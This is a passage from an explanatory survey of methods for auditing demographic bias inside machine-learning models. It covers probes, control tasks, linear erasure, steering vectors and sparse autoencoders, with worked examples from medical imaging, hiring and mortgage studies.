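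The labels affected the results more than the type of probe did. Linear probes recovered sex almost perfectly from biographies labeled by their pronouns, but did poorly on a hate-speech dataset that labels only the groups a comment attacks. In that dataset, a comment that mentions women without attacking them has no label for women, so a probe that detects the mention is scored as wrong.

### Memorized answers

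A probe can also score well by memorizing the label for each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. If a probe can identify the word "the" from its vector, it can memorize the part of speech of "the", even if the model has computed nothing about grammar. A probe that predicts sex could likewise memorize that Karen is a woman's name.

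To measure this, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random type, which was the same everywhere the word appeared. They call this a *control task*. No language model could have learned these random types, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing them. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

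| Probe | Real word types | Random word types | Selectivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Much smaller network | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network learned the random types nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Even the linear probe memorized many of the random types.

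Comparing the model with an untrained one is another useful check. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with random ones, a linear probe still identified 96.3% of parts of speech correctly, far better than chance. The untrained layers can't have learned any grammar, but they pass on enough information to identify the word.

An auditor can adapt the control task by assigning each first name to a random group. The auditor can also test the probe on names that were not in its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses this approach for counting the letters in words and argues that it makes memorization impossible.

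Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, recommends it for interpreting probes. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to choosing probes by selectivity because this favors probes that are bad at memorizing. It argues that a more complex probe is less likely to misrepresent what the model has learned. Which view is right for an audit depends on the audit's purpose. If the audit is testing whether someone could recover applicants' sex from stored vectors, it doesn't matter that the probe does so by memorizing names. But memorization would give a false answer about whether the model itself has learned to group names by sex.

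### When few texts mention a group

A probe's score also depends on how many of the test inputs contain any information about a group. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, wrote 340 matched pairs of sentences for each of four attributes: sex, race, religion and age. A pair might describe a man and a woman in the same job. They ran the sentences through six language models, and linear probes separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute.

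The researchers then tested sets of 300 sentences in which only 30% had a cue. The rest referred to "a person" or "an individual" and had random group labels. The AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

Hai and Li derive the highest AUC that any probe could reach on such a mixture:

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here α is the share of texts with a cue. The *separation*, s, is the distance between the centers of the two groups' clusters of vectors, measured in standard deviations within a cluster. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

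The three terms cover the possible cases when drawing one text from each group. The probability that both texts have a cue is α². Their scores then differ by s on average, with a standard deviation of √2, so the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). The probability that only one text has a cue is 2α(1 − α). The text without a cue lies midway between the clusters, so the average difference is s/2. If neither text has a cue, the probe ranks them correctly with probability 1/2.

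With a separation of 8, Φ(8/√2) is 1.000 and Φ(8/(2√2)) is 0.998. If every text has a cue, the AUC is 1.000. If 30% do, it is

0.09 × 1.000 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.754

A separation of 40 would raise this only to 0.755. The separations that Hai and Li measured ranged from about 8 to 40, so a perfect AUC on matched pairs doesn't show which model distinguishes the groups most strongly. Their template sentences also exaggerated the separation, which fell by about half or more after a language model paraphrased the sentences. The AUC still stayed at 0.98 or higher.

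Seventy percent of the sentences had random labels, which no method could predict, so the drop from 1.00 to about 0.75 doesn't mean that the models lost information. An auditor who wants to know how a model represents texts that do mention a group should score those texts separately.

### How much data a null result needs

When a representation contains no group information, the AUC still varies around 0.5 by chance. With n test examples divided equally between the groups, its standard deviation is about 1/√(3n). For 300 examples this is 0.033, so the AUC must exceed 0.5 by 1.645 × 0.033, or 0.055, to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

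If the separation is above about 6 and cues are rare, the best possible AUC exceeds 0.5 by roughly α. The smallest detectable share of texts with a cue is then

α* ≈ 1.645 / √(3n)

For 300 texts, the threshold is 5.5%, or about 16 texts. Even an ideal probe would detect the group information only half the time at this threshold. Detecting it 80% of the time requires a share of nearly 9%. If 2% of documents mention a group, the auditor needs about 5,300 test documents for an 80% chance of detecting it. Weaker cues need to be more common to be detected. With a separation of 1, the threshold for 300 texts is about 20%.

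Real audits need more data than this. Many auditors use cross-validation, which uses each example for training in some rounds and for testing in another. The AUC then varies more by chance, so Hai and Li multiply its standard deviation by 1.4, which roughly doubles the data required. Real probes also perform worse than the ideal one, and in simulations the share of texts with a cue had to be 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold. Using a non-linear probe does not make up for a small sample. With 300 sentences, a small network typically had an AUC 0.015 below the linear probe's.

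As with a swap audit that is too small, a null result below the threshold doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

The formula assumes that the clusters are normally distributed with equal spread, and that texts without a cue lie midway between them and contain no information about the group. The midway position was a reasonable approximation in 22 of the 24 combinations. But a probe trained only on sentences about men and women could also tell mostly male occupations from mostly female ones in sentences about "a person", with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, so supposedly neutral texts did contain some information about the group.

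Most nurses are women, so a document about nursing gives a clue to the person's sex without mentioning it. Random labels kept such clues from affecting the main experiment, but real labels aren't random. When Hai and Li made the labels of the neutral sentences match the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC leveled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as explicit cues became rare, instead of falling to 0.5. The formula therefore gives a limit on what explicit cues can contribute, and a higher AUC on real documents would suggest that the rest of the text also reveals the group.

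### Race in medical scans

Data can also contain group information that people can't perceive. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99. It was still 0.96 to 0.98 on a different dataset from the one used in training, so the networks weren't just relying on imaging practices specific to one hospital.

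The researchers also tried to predict race from other things that might explain the result.

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size combined | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

None of these explanations comes close to accounting for the chest X-ray results. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, hardly affected performance either, and the networks usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They even worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. However, when the team trained a network on data with equal rates of disease in each group, the AUC was only 0.75. Disease may matter more than the other checks suggest, or balancing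 the data may have left too few images for training.

Race is easier to predict from some kinds of scan than others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't transfer well. The study attributes the race predictions to known differences between the groups of patients.

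To test what group information diagnostic networks retain, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) kept all but their last layer fixed and trained a new last layer to predict patients' traits. Training a whole network to predict race would show only what the scans contain. The diagnostic networks' representations of chest X-rays, eye images and skin images contained considerable information about age, race and sex. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a linear probe on a fixed X-ray model identified such traits better than three experienced radiologists did on 480 scans.

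### What encoded race shows about a diagnosis

Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race, although their study measured no new disparities. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses racial information for diagnosis. The last layer of a diagnostic network combines features using one set of weights and the probe learns another, so the probe may rely on features that the last layer ignores.

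| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Group B, ill | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Group A, healthy | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Group B, healthy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A network that adds the features diagnoses everyone correctly, and its output doesn't depend on the group, even though a probe can identify everyone's group by subtracting the same features. Glocker and colleagues contrast this with the case in which the same weights separate the ill from the healthy and one group from the other, so the diagnosis inevitably reflects race. A probe would succeed in both cases, so we need a different test to find out whether a model uses the group information.

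In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that a successful probe may mean little. They ran 230,697 chest X-rays through six existing image models, and linear probes distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.90. Four of the models had been trained on everyday images instead of medical ones. These four can hardly have learned to connect race with disease in X-rays, so they must have passed on information from the scans, like ELMo's untrained layers. Removing the part of the representation that linearly predicts race lowered the average AUC for detecting medical findings by only 0.0015.

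Representations may also differ between groups for legitimate reasons. In CheXpert, Black patients are five to eight years younger on average than Asian and White patients, and 33% of their scans show fluid around the lungs, compared with 41% for White patients. A network that detects this fluid perfectly will therefore produce different representations for the two groups on average. To correct for such differences, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test scans so that the groups had the same size, age distribution and disease rates, which removed part of the gap in error rates between groups.

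### Plots of embeddings

Researchers often plot embeddings to see whether groups form separate clusters. An embedding may have hundreds of dimensions, so they first reduce it to two. One method, *principal component analysis*, finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Researchers plot each input's position along two of these directions and color the points by race, sex or diagnosis. If the direction that separates ill patients from healthy ones also separates two groups, the model may be giving those groups different disease scores.

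Judging by eye whether groups differ in a representation is unreliable, so Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, added the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. It finds the point along an axis where the shares of two groups falling below that point differ most. Ten of their 12 comparisons between sexes and races showed a significant difference. But with enough scans, even a small difference is significant. The CheXpert test set has 29,844 scans of White patients and 2,746 of Black patients. If those scans were independent, a gap of less than three percentage points would be enough for significance. Auditors should therefore also report the size of the gap.

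A plot can also hide group information completely. Suppose each embedding has three entries. The first two vary widely, with standard deviations of 10 and 5, and are unrelated to the group. The third is always 1 for group A and −1 for group B. A two-dimensional plot made with principal component analysis keeps the first two entries because they vary most, so the groups look mixed, but a linear probe would identify everyone's group from the third entry.

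Another common method, *t-SNE*, is designed to keep inputs that are close together in the embedding close together on the page. It distorts larger distances, so the gap between two clusters on the plot may not reflect how different they are, and changing the settings can change the clusters. If 78% of the points represent White patients and the program draws them last, they may also cover the other points. Plots can suggest what to test, but overlapping colors aren't evidence that the embedding lacks group information.

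### Linear erasure

If a linear probe can find the group, an obvious response is to delete the direction it uses. For a vector h and a direction n of length 1, this gives

h′ = h − (h · n) n

In the table of four patients, the group direction is (1, −1)/√2. Deleting it turns the vectors of both ill patients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), into (0.5, 0.5), and those of both healthy patients into (−0.5, −0.5). The vectors still show whether a patient is ill, but no longer show which group the patient belongs to.

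A representation may reveal the group in several directions. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel and others introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe to predict the group, removes the direction the probe used, and repeats until a new probe does no better than chance. *LEACE*, which Belrose and others introduced in 2023, calculates in one step the smallest change that makes the average vector the same in every group. A linear probe trained in the ordinary way on the changed vectors then does no better than a constant guess.

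A representation can still contain group information when the groups have equal averages. In the rent and pay example, both groups already average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, but multiplying each person's two entries still identifies their group.

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg examined word embeddings from which other researchers had tried to remove gender. A word such as "nurse" was no longer closer to female words than to male ones, but words with similar gender stereotypes were still close to one another, and a classifier could use this to recover the stereotype.

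In a more recent example from medical imaging, Kim and colleagues used linear regression to predict each trait's contribution to the representation and subtracted it. A small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, higher than the averages of 0.94 and 0.83 that linear probes had achieved before the removal. A linear probe can therefore underestimate how much group information a representation contains and fail to detect what remains after erasure.

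*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate group information during training instead of erasing it afterwards. The method divides the entries of an embedding into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it doesn't. Training penalizes statistical dependence on the protected attribute in the Fair Space and rewards it in the Sensitive Space. The team tested the method on celebrity photographs, using features from the image model CLIP, with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows how accurately probes identified sex, compared with 50% for guessing.

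| Probe | Embedding used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Full embedding from ordinary training | 98–99% |
| Linear | Fair Space | 50–64% |
| Small neural network | Fair Space | 89–97% |

The penalty uses a measure that can detect non-linear dependence, but in practice it seems to have removed mainly the linear part. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, a small network identified sex from the Fair Space with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for a model trained without any fairness method. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces linear dependence but doesn't remove the attribute entirely.

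That may still be worthwhile, because the classifier in their main tests is linear and can't easily use what the small network found. In a test on predicting which faces people had labeled attractive, the gap between the rates for men and women fell from 53 percentage points to 18 with a linear classifier, and from 54 to 23 with a non-linear one. An auditor should therefore choose a probe at least as flexible as whatever will use the representation. A linear probe isn't enough if a company plans to share its embeddings, because others could train any model on them.

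Removing all group information would also limit accuracy. If 60% of one group and 20% of another would repay a loan, a lender whose representation contains no group information has to approve the same share of both. Whatever share it chooses, the two groups' error rates will add up to at least 40%.

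## Testing whether a model uses the group information it contains

A model can contain group information that never affects its decisions, as in the earlier example of four patients. It may also use the information in an early layer and leave traces of it that later layers don't use. To find out whether the information matters, an auditor has to change the representation while the model is running and see whether the output changes. The auditor can remove the group information or *steer* the model by adding a vector that shifts the representation toward one group.

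### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed the removal test in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied grammar rather than bias in BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from each word's vector. They then used iterative nullspace projection to remove every direction in which a linear probe could find the property. Finally, they passed the changed vector to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

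Removing anything from a vector can do damage, so the experiment included a control in which the same number of random directions were removed. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Right word after removal | Right word after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
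| Part of speech (45 types) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Removing the directions that encode the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for random directions, so BERT's output layer relies on something in those part-of-speech directions.

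The removed directions might also carry other information. To check, the researchers gave the model the correct label back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations. Removing grammatical relations eliminated 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing random ones was almost as destructive, so the result is weak evidence about grammatical relations in particular.

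A null result applies only to the layer and task tested. When BERT had to predict a hidden word from context, removing information about phrase boundaries did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to between 56% and 57%. Linear removal can also leave behind information that later, non-linear layers can use.

An auditor looking for bias should compare decisions as well as accuracy, because a lender's model could stay equally accurate while approving different people. Likewise, Kim and colleagues removed race from chest X-ray representations with little effect on overall performance, but some patients' scores could still have changed.

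An alternative is to retrain the model. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to forget a concept such as gender or race while retaining related concepts, then compared a classifier's output with and without that concept. They checked their estimates against the effect of editing the texts by hand. Unlike removing information during a run, retraining produces a different model, so it does not test the original.

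### Steering with a difference of means

For steering, researchers usually calculate the vector from two sets of texts:

v = average of h over the first set − average of h over the second set

They then add a multiple of it to the representation h during a run:

h̃ = h + αv

For example, suppose each representation has two entries, which average (5, 2) for texts by experts and (3, 1) for texts by novices. The difference, v, is (2, 1). Steering a representation of (4, 4) with α = 1 gives (6, 5), and with α = 5 it gives (14, 9). If no ordinary text produces a first entry above 7, the second result is outside the model's normal range.

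In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used this method to study how three open models represent a user's expertise. Their expert sentences included "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and their novice sentences described someone just starting to learn. An expertise score measures how far a representation lies along the resulting vector:

E = h · v / |v|

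The models answered 100 questions in each of 20 occupations. Every question ended with a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer."

Several checks suggest that the score measures something like expertise. It was higher when the user's job matched the question, higher for adults than for children, and, in two of the three models, higher for college graduates. Steering toward expertise also made the models' answers harder to read, according to standard formulas based on sentence length and vocabulary. Fuentes and Mueller chose the steering strength partly by checking that the text stayed fluent.

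They then steered the models while they screened the 111 information technology résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used.

| Model | Hired when steered toward novice | Hired without steering | Hired when steered toward expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The result is clearest for Gemma-2 2B, whose hiring rate moved about 25 points in each direction. For Gemma-2 9B, only steering toward novice had an effect, which could mean that the steering disrupted the model more generally.

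Results from Llama show why steering can't establish what a model normally does. Steering Llama toward a lower expertise score cut hiring by more than half. Without steering, however, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so differences in expertise score evidently don't explain its normal decisions.

### Differences by race, sex and income

The study's abstract reports that race, gender and socioeconomic status influence the models' representation of expertise, even when the models' outputs show no disparity. In Gemma-2 2B, for example, White and Black users had higher average expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while the reading level of the model's answers hardly varied by race.

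But according to the figure caption, the differences by race and gender in these results were not significant. For the hiring task, the main text again reports that internal signals differ between groups, while the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in expertise scores or hiring rates. Gemma-2 2B's average scores for Black and White men and women ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07.

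The evidence of bias by income is stronger, but that bias wasn't hidden, because the reading level of the answers also differed by income. Fuentes and Mueller also report significant differences within particular occupations, but with 20 occupations, three models and several attributes, some would probably occur by chance. The study therefore gives little support for a hidden bias by race or sex.

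The outputs don't prove equal treatment either. With 111 résumés, the confidence intervals for hiring rates extend up to nine percentage points on each side, so the test could have missed a moderate gap.

### Mortgages with equal outcomes

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England, has a much stronger test of outputs. It asked Google's Gemma-3 12B to approve or deny mortgage applications in 1,500 matched pairs. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name.

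The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favoring the White name and 10 favoring the Black name (p = 0.83). If the pairs are independent, an audit of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.9 percentage points, so this is good evidence of equal outcomes for these names and this prompt.

Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the representations of White-name applications from those of their Black-name partners and averaged the results. The length of this average difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, which they interpret as the model amplifying information about race. But the representations themselves also got longer, and the difference was about 1% of their length both at layer 24, where it started to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

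In the final layer the length fell to about 8, which they interpret as a safeguard that suppresses the information. But many language models rescale their representations just before producing a word, and that could also explain the drop.

The steering test used 100 of the pairs and multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40. The model had originally approved 32 of the White-name applications. At the highest strength, steering these toward Black names at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Steering Black-name applications toward White names turned far fewer denials into approvals.

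They see this asymmetry as evidence of a bias that works in one direction. It could also arise if the model's denials are further from the decision threshold than its approvals. Suppose approved applications score 2 points above the threshold and denied ones score 6 points below it. A vector that can shift scores by 4 points in either direction would reverse every approval but no denials. The model denied roughly 70% of applications, including some with very low credit scores, so many denials may have been far from the threshold.

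The asymmetry also differs between models. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering was most effective on applications with Black names. The results for Llama-3.1 8B were unreliable because, at the layers where steering had an effect, the model assigned less than half of its probability to the two permitted answers.

For the placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann calculated vectors from pairs of names within the same race. These vectors were much shorter than those between Black and White names and changed far fewer decisions. The difference in length shows that Black and White names differ systematically inside the model. But multiplying a shorter vector by the same number changes the model's internal state less, so the test can't show that direction matters more than length.

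The same problem affects a test that added the vector from layer 46 at layer 24. The vector reversed every approval when scaled to only 10 times its length, and the paper concludes that the late difference is still relevant to decisions. However, the layer 46 vector is also much longer than layer 24's own vector.

### Whether strong steering is a fair test

Steering at 40 times the average difference might disrupt the model regardless of the direction used. Even if the direction matters, steering that far may put the model in a state that no real application would produce.

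The push is large. If the average difference is 1% as long as the representation, multiplying it by 40 gives a vector 40% as long. Individual names may shift the representation by more than the average, but probably by much less than 40% of its length.

Steering can multiply a small effect enough to change decisions. Suppose a Black name lowers an application's score by 0.05 points, and the application starts 1.5 points above the approval threshold. Changing the name leaves it 1.45 points above, so the model still approves it. Steering at 40 times the difference lowers the score by 2 points, so the model denies it. In Gemma-3, Tripathy and Buckmann found no significant effect of names on scores, so either the normal effect is too small to detect or the model responds differently to very strong steering.

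Research on steering in general suggests that a vector's direction does matter. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared vectors for various behaviors with three controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors calculated from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, and the controls had almost none. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a random direction also had almost no effect in tests where learned vectors had large effects.

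The mortgage study includes a partial control of this kind. Steering approved Black-name applications toward White names, with a vector of the same length, also changed few decisions. This makes it less likely that any large change to its activations would cause Gemma-3 to deny applications.

Steering doesn't always move a model in the intended direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 30% to 50% of inputs. In its own experiments, the steering vector had the wrong sign at most layers in three of four tasks. Steering at a few layers is therefore not a reliable way for an auditor to infer which group a model would disadvantage.

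None of these controls shows that a steered state could occur with a real input. The table compares the available checks.

| Check | Rules out disruption from any large push | Shows that the state is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled-label vector of equal length | Yes | No |
| Within-race vector of a different length | No | No |
| Fluent output after steering | Partly | Partly |
| Edit no larger than the natural difference | Mostly | Mostly |
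| Same result from a real change to the text | Yes | Yes |

Fluency is only a partial check because a model can write normal sentences from an abnormal state. In the mortgage study, the answers wouldn't have shown whether the model was fluent, since the program allowed only two possible answers.

In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) describe an edit designed to keep the representation realistic. They split a representation into a part from which no linear probe can recover the group and a part that contains the group information. They keep the first part and use it to predict the second part for a text about the other group, based on real texts about that group. They then compare a classifier's response to the edited representation with its response to a text that someone has changed.

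If an auditor can change the text, a swap is simpler and measures the effect directly. Editing representations is more useful when nobody can write a sensible matched version of the text, or when the auditor has already found a gap with a swap and wants to know which internal information caused it.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used a four-step method based on small edits of this kind to remove the hiring gaps they had found with detailed prompts.

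1. *Find the averages.* They ran short invented scenarios about people of different races and sexes through the model and averaged the representations for each group, at each layer.
2. *Find the direction.* They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. *Find the midpoint.* They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the value b halfway between them.
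4. *Move every representation to the midpoint* while the model assesses real résumés:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The edit moves each representation to the midpoint between the group averages along the directions for race and sex, at every word and every layer. For example, if the group averages lie at 40 and 44 along the direction for race, the edit moves a representation at 45 by 3 units, to 42. Deleting the direction would move it by 45 units, to 0, where no normal representation lies. In early trials, deletion left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

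The midpoint edit reduced gaps of up to 12 percentage points to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1. It was derived from invented scenarios but also worked on real résumés and across different company descriptions. Nguyen and Tan (2025), whom Karvonen and Marks cite, had used a related method to roughly halve racial bias in two smaller models, but that method worked poorly with new prompts.

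The edit also reduced the preference for applicants from historically Black colleges, even though its direction came from scenarios that didn't involve those colleges. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

Of the studies here, Karvonen and Marks's gives the best evidence that models use racial information in decisions. The gap appeared without any steering, and removing the information with a small edit nearly eliminated it. A comparison with an equally large edit in a random direction would strengthen this evidence. Average acceptance rates, which can affect the size of a gap, changed by at most 1.8 points, but Karvonen and Marks measured this in settings where the models had shown no bias.

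The method lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that uses a commercial model through a website can't apply it.

### Turning an edited representation into text

A representation is a list of numbers, so it is hard to tell what an edit to it has changed. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) convert edited representations back into text that people can read.

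Researchers computed one vector for each of a set of short online biographies. To change men's biographies into women's, they adjusted the men's vectors to have the same average and spread as the women's. A language model trained to turn vectors into text then generated a draft from each edited vector. Several times over, the program computed the draft's vector, compared it with the edited one, and revised the text to bring the two closer.

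Converting vectors into text is imperfect even without an edit, so the researchers used text converted from unedited vectors as the baseline. Changing men's biographies to women's made "Ms" and women's names more common than in the baseline, as expected, but it also often replaced the "Dr." in doctors' biographies with "Ms". Changing women's biographies to men's made "developer" more common. The representation of sex therefore includes stereotypes about work as well as names and pronouns.

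Readers of the altered biographies usually perceived the intended sex. They thought 82% of the biographies changed from female to male were about men, compared with 3% of the originals. For biographies changed from male to female, the share they thought were about women rose from 10% to 86%.

After LEACE erased sex from the vectors, readers took 66% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 11%, and found the person's sex unclear in only 8%. So even when a linear probe can't recover a person's sex from a vector, the corresponding text may not be neutral.

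Converting an edited vector back into text can introduce other changes. In one biography of a Florida lawyer, the conversion changed a year as well as the lawyer's sex. And since the program learned from real texts, it might produce a plausible biography even from a vector that no biography would have. An auditor can check for this by computing the new text's vector and measuring how far it is from the edited one. The auditor can also give the new text to the model under test, which turns the edit into an ordinary swap.

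### Looking for race with sparse autoencoders

All of these edits use a direction that researchers calculated from labeled examples. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns, without labels, to rewrite each representation as a combination of a few *features* from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept, so an auditor could find the one for race and switch it off.

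In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used hospital discharge notes to look for features in two Gemma-2 models that predict a patient's race. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The SAE feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to terms such as "African-American", and its activation strength alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. But it also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

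They next strengthened this feature while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening features for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

These increases overstate the effect of race. The researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many patients it caused the models to judge at risk. The feature also responds to violence and imprisonment, so strengthening it may have added those ideas along with race. Stating the patient's race in otherwise identical notes would be a cleaner test.

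Switching the feature off worked well on a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with a cocaine problem, the smaller model described a Black patient 88% of the time. Asking it to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%.

On more realistic tasks, such as assessing risks from a patient's notes, Ahsan and Wallace switched off seven to nine race features at once. This had no effect on the racial difference in three of five tests and reduced it only slightly in the other two. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five. They suggest that in complex cases, information about race may be spread over many features and mixed with medical concepts.

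Tripathy and Buckmann had even less success with the mortgage applications. The features that differed most between Black and White names had no recognizable connection with race, but steering with the average difference still changed the model's decisions. An auditor who searched only for a race feature might wrongly conclude that the model had no information about race.

Feature descriptions can also mislead. A public catalog described one feature as responding to references to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Auditors should check what a feature responds to in the kind of text they are auditing.

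### Whether an unexpressed association is a bias

Researchers disagree about whether a model is biased if it associates a group with a trait but the association doesn't affect its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller consider a model biased if an irrelevant attribute such as race affects its internal representation of someone's abilities, whether or not the output changes. Karvonen and Marks aim only to remove bias from decisions, and accept that a model may still represent the stereotype that nurses are women.

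One argument for the broader definition is that an association with no effect in one prompt may have an effect in another, as Karvonen and Marks's own hiring tests suggest. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore propose that regulators require tests of internal representations as well as outputs.

A model needs to represent stereotypes to recognize them in a text or explain why a remark is offensive. Race can also be relevant to some medical questions, so Ahsan and Wallace don't try to remove it completely. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that removing such information might make a model less capable.

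Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that developers could be required to show that steering a model by adding a demographic vector doesn't systematically change its decisions. Without a limit on the vector's length, almost any model that represents race might fail, including one that treats every real applicant equally. A fairer rule would limit the length to the largest difference that real applications produce.

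An unexpressed association seems better described as a risk of bias than as a bias, because it has not yet changed a decision about anyone. An auditor who finds one can then repeat the swap test with the prompts, company descriptions and acceptance limits that the deployed system will use.

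## Finding bias in the dataset itself

Models pick up many of their biases from training data, so an auditor can look for bias there before anyone trains a model. For counterfactual testing, the auditor can hide or edit part of each record and check what happens to the correct answer. For embedding analysis, the auditor can compute embeddings of the records and look for groups that are missing, unusual or badly labeled.

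Most of this work looks for *dataset bias*, meaning patterns that come from how people collected or labeled the data and that don't hold elsewhere. Dataset bias overlaps only partly with unfairness to social groups. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of a collection of indoor furniture pictures, which is mostly free of social bias but represents the world very badly.

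### Predicting the answer from half the question

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (*entailment*), possibly true (*neutral*) or definitely false (*contradiction*). To build SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

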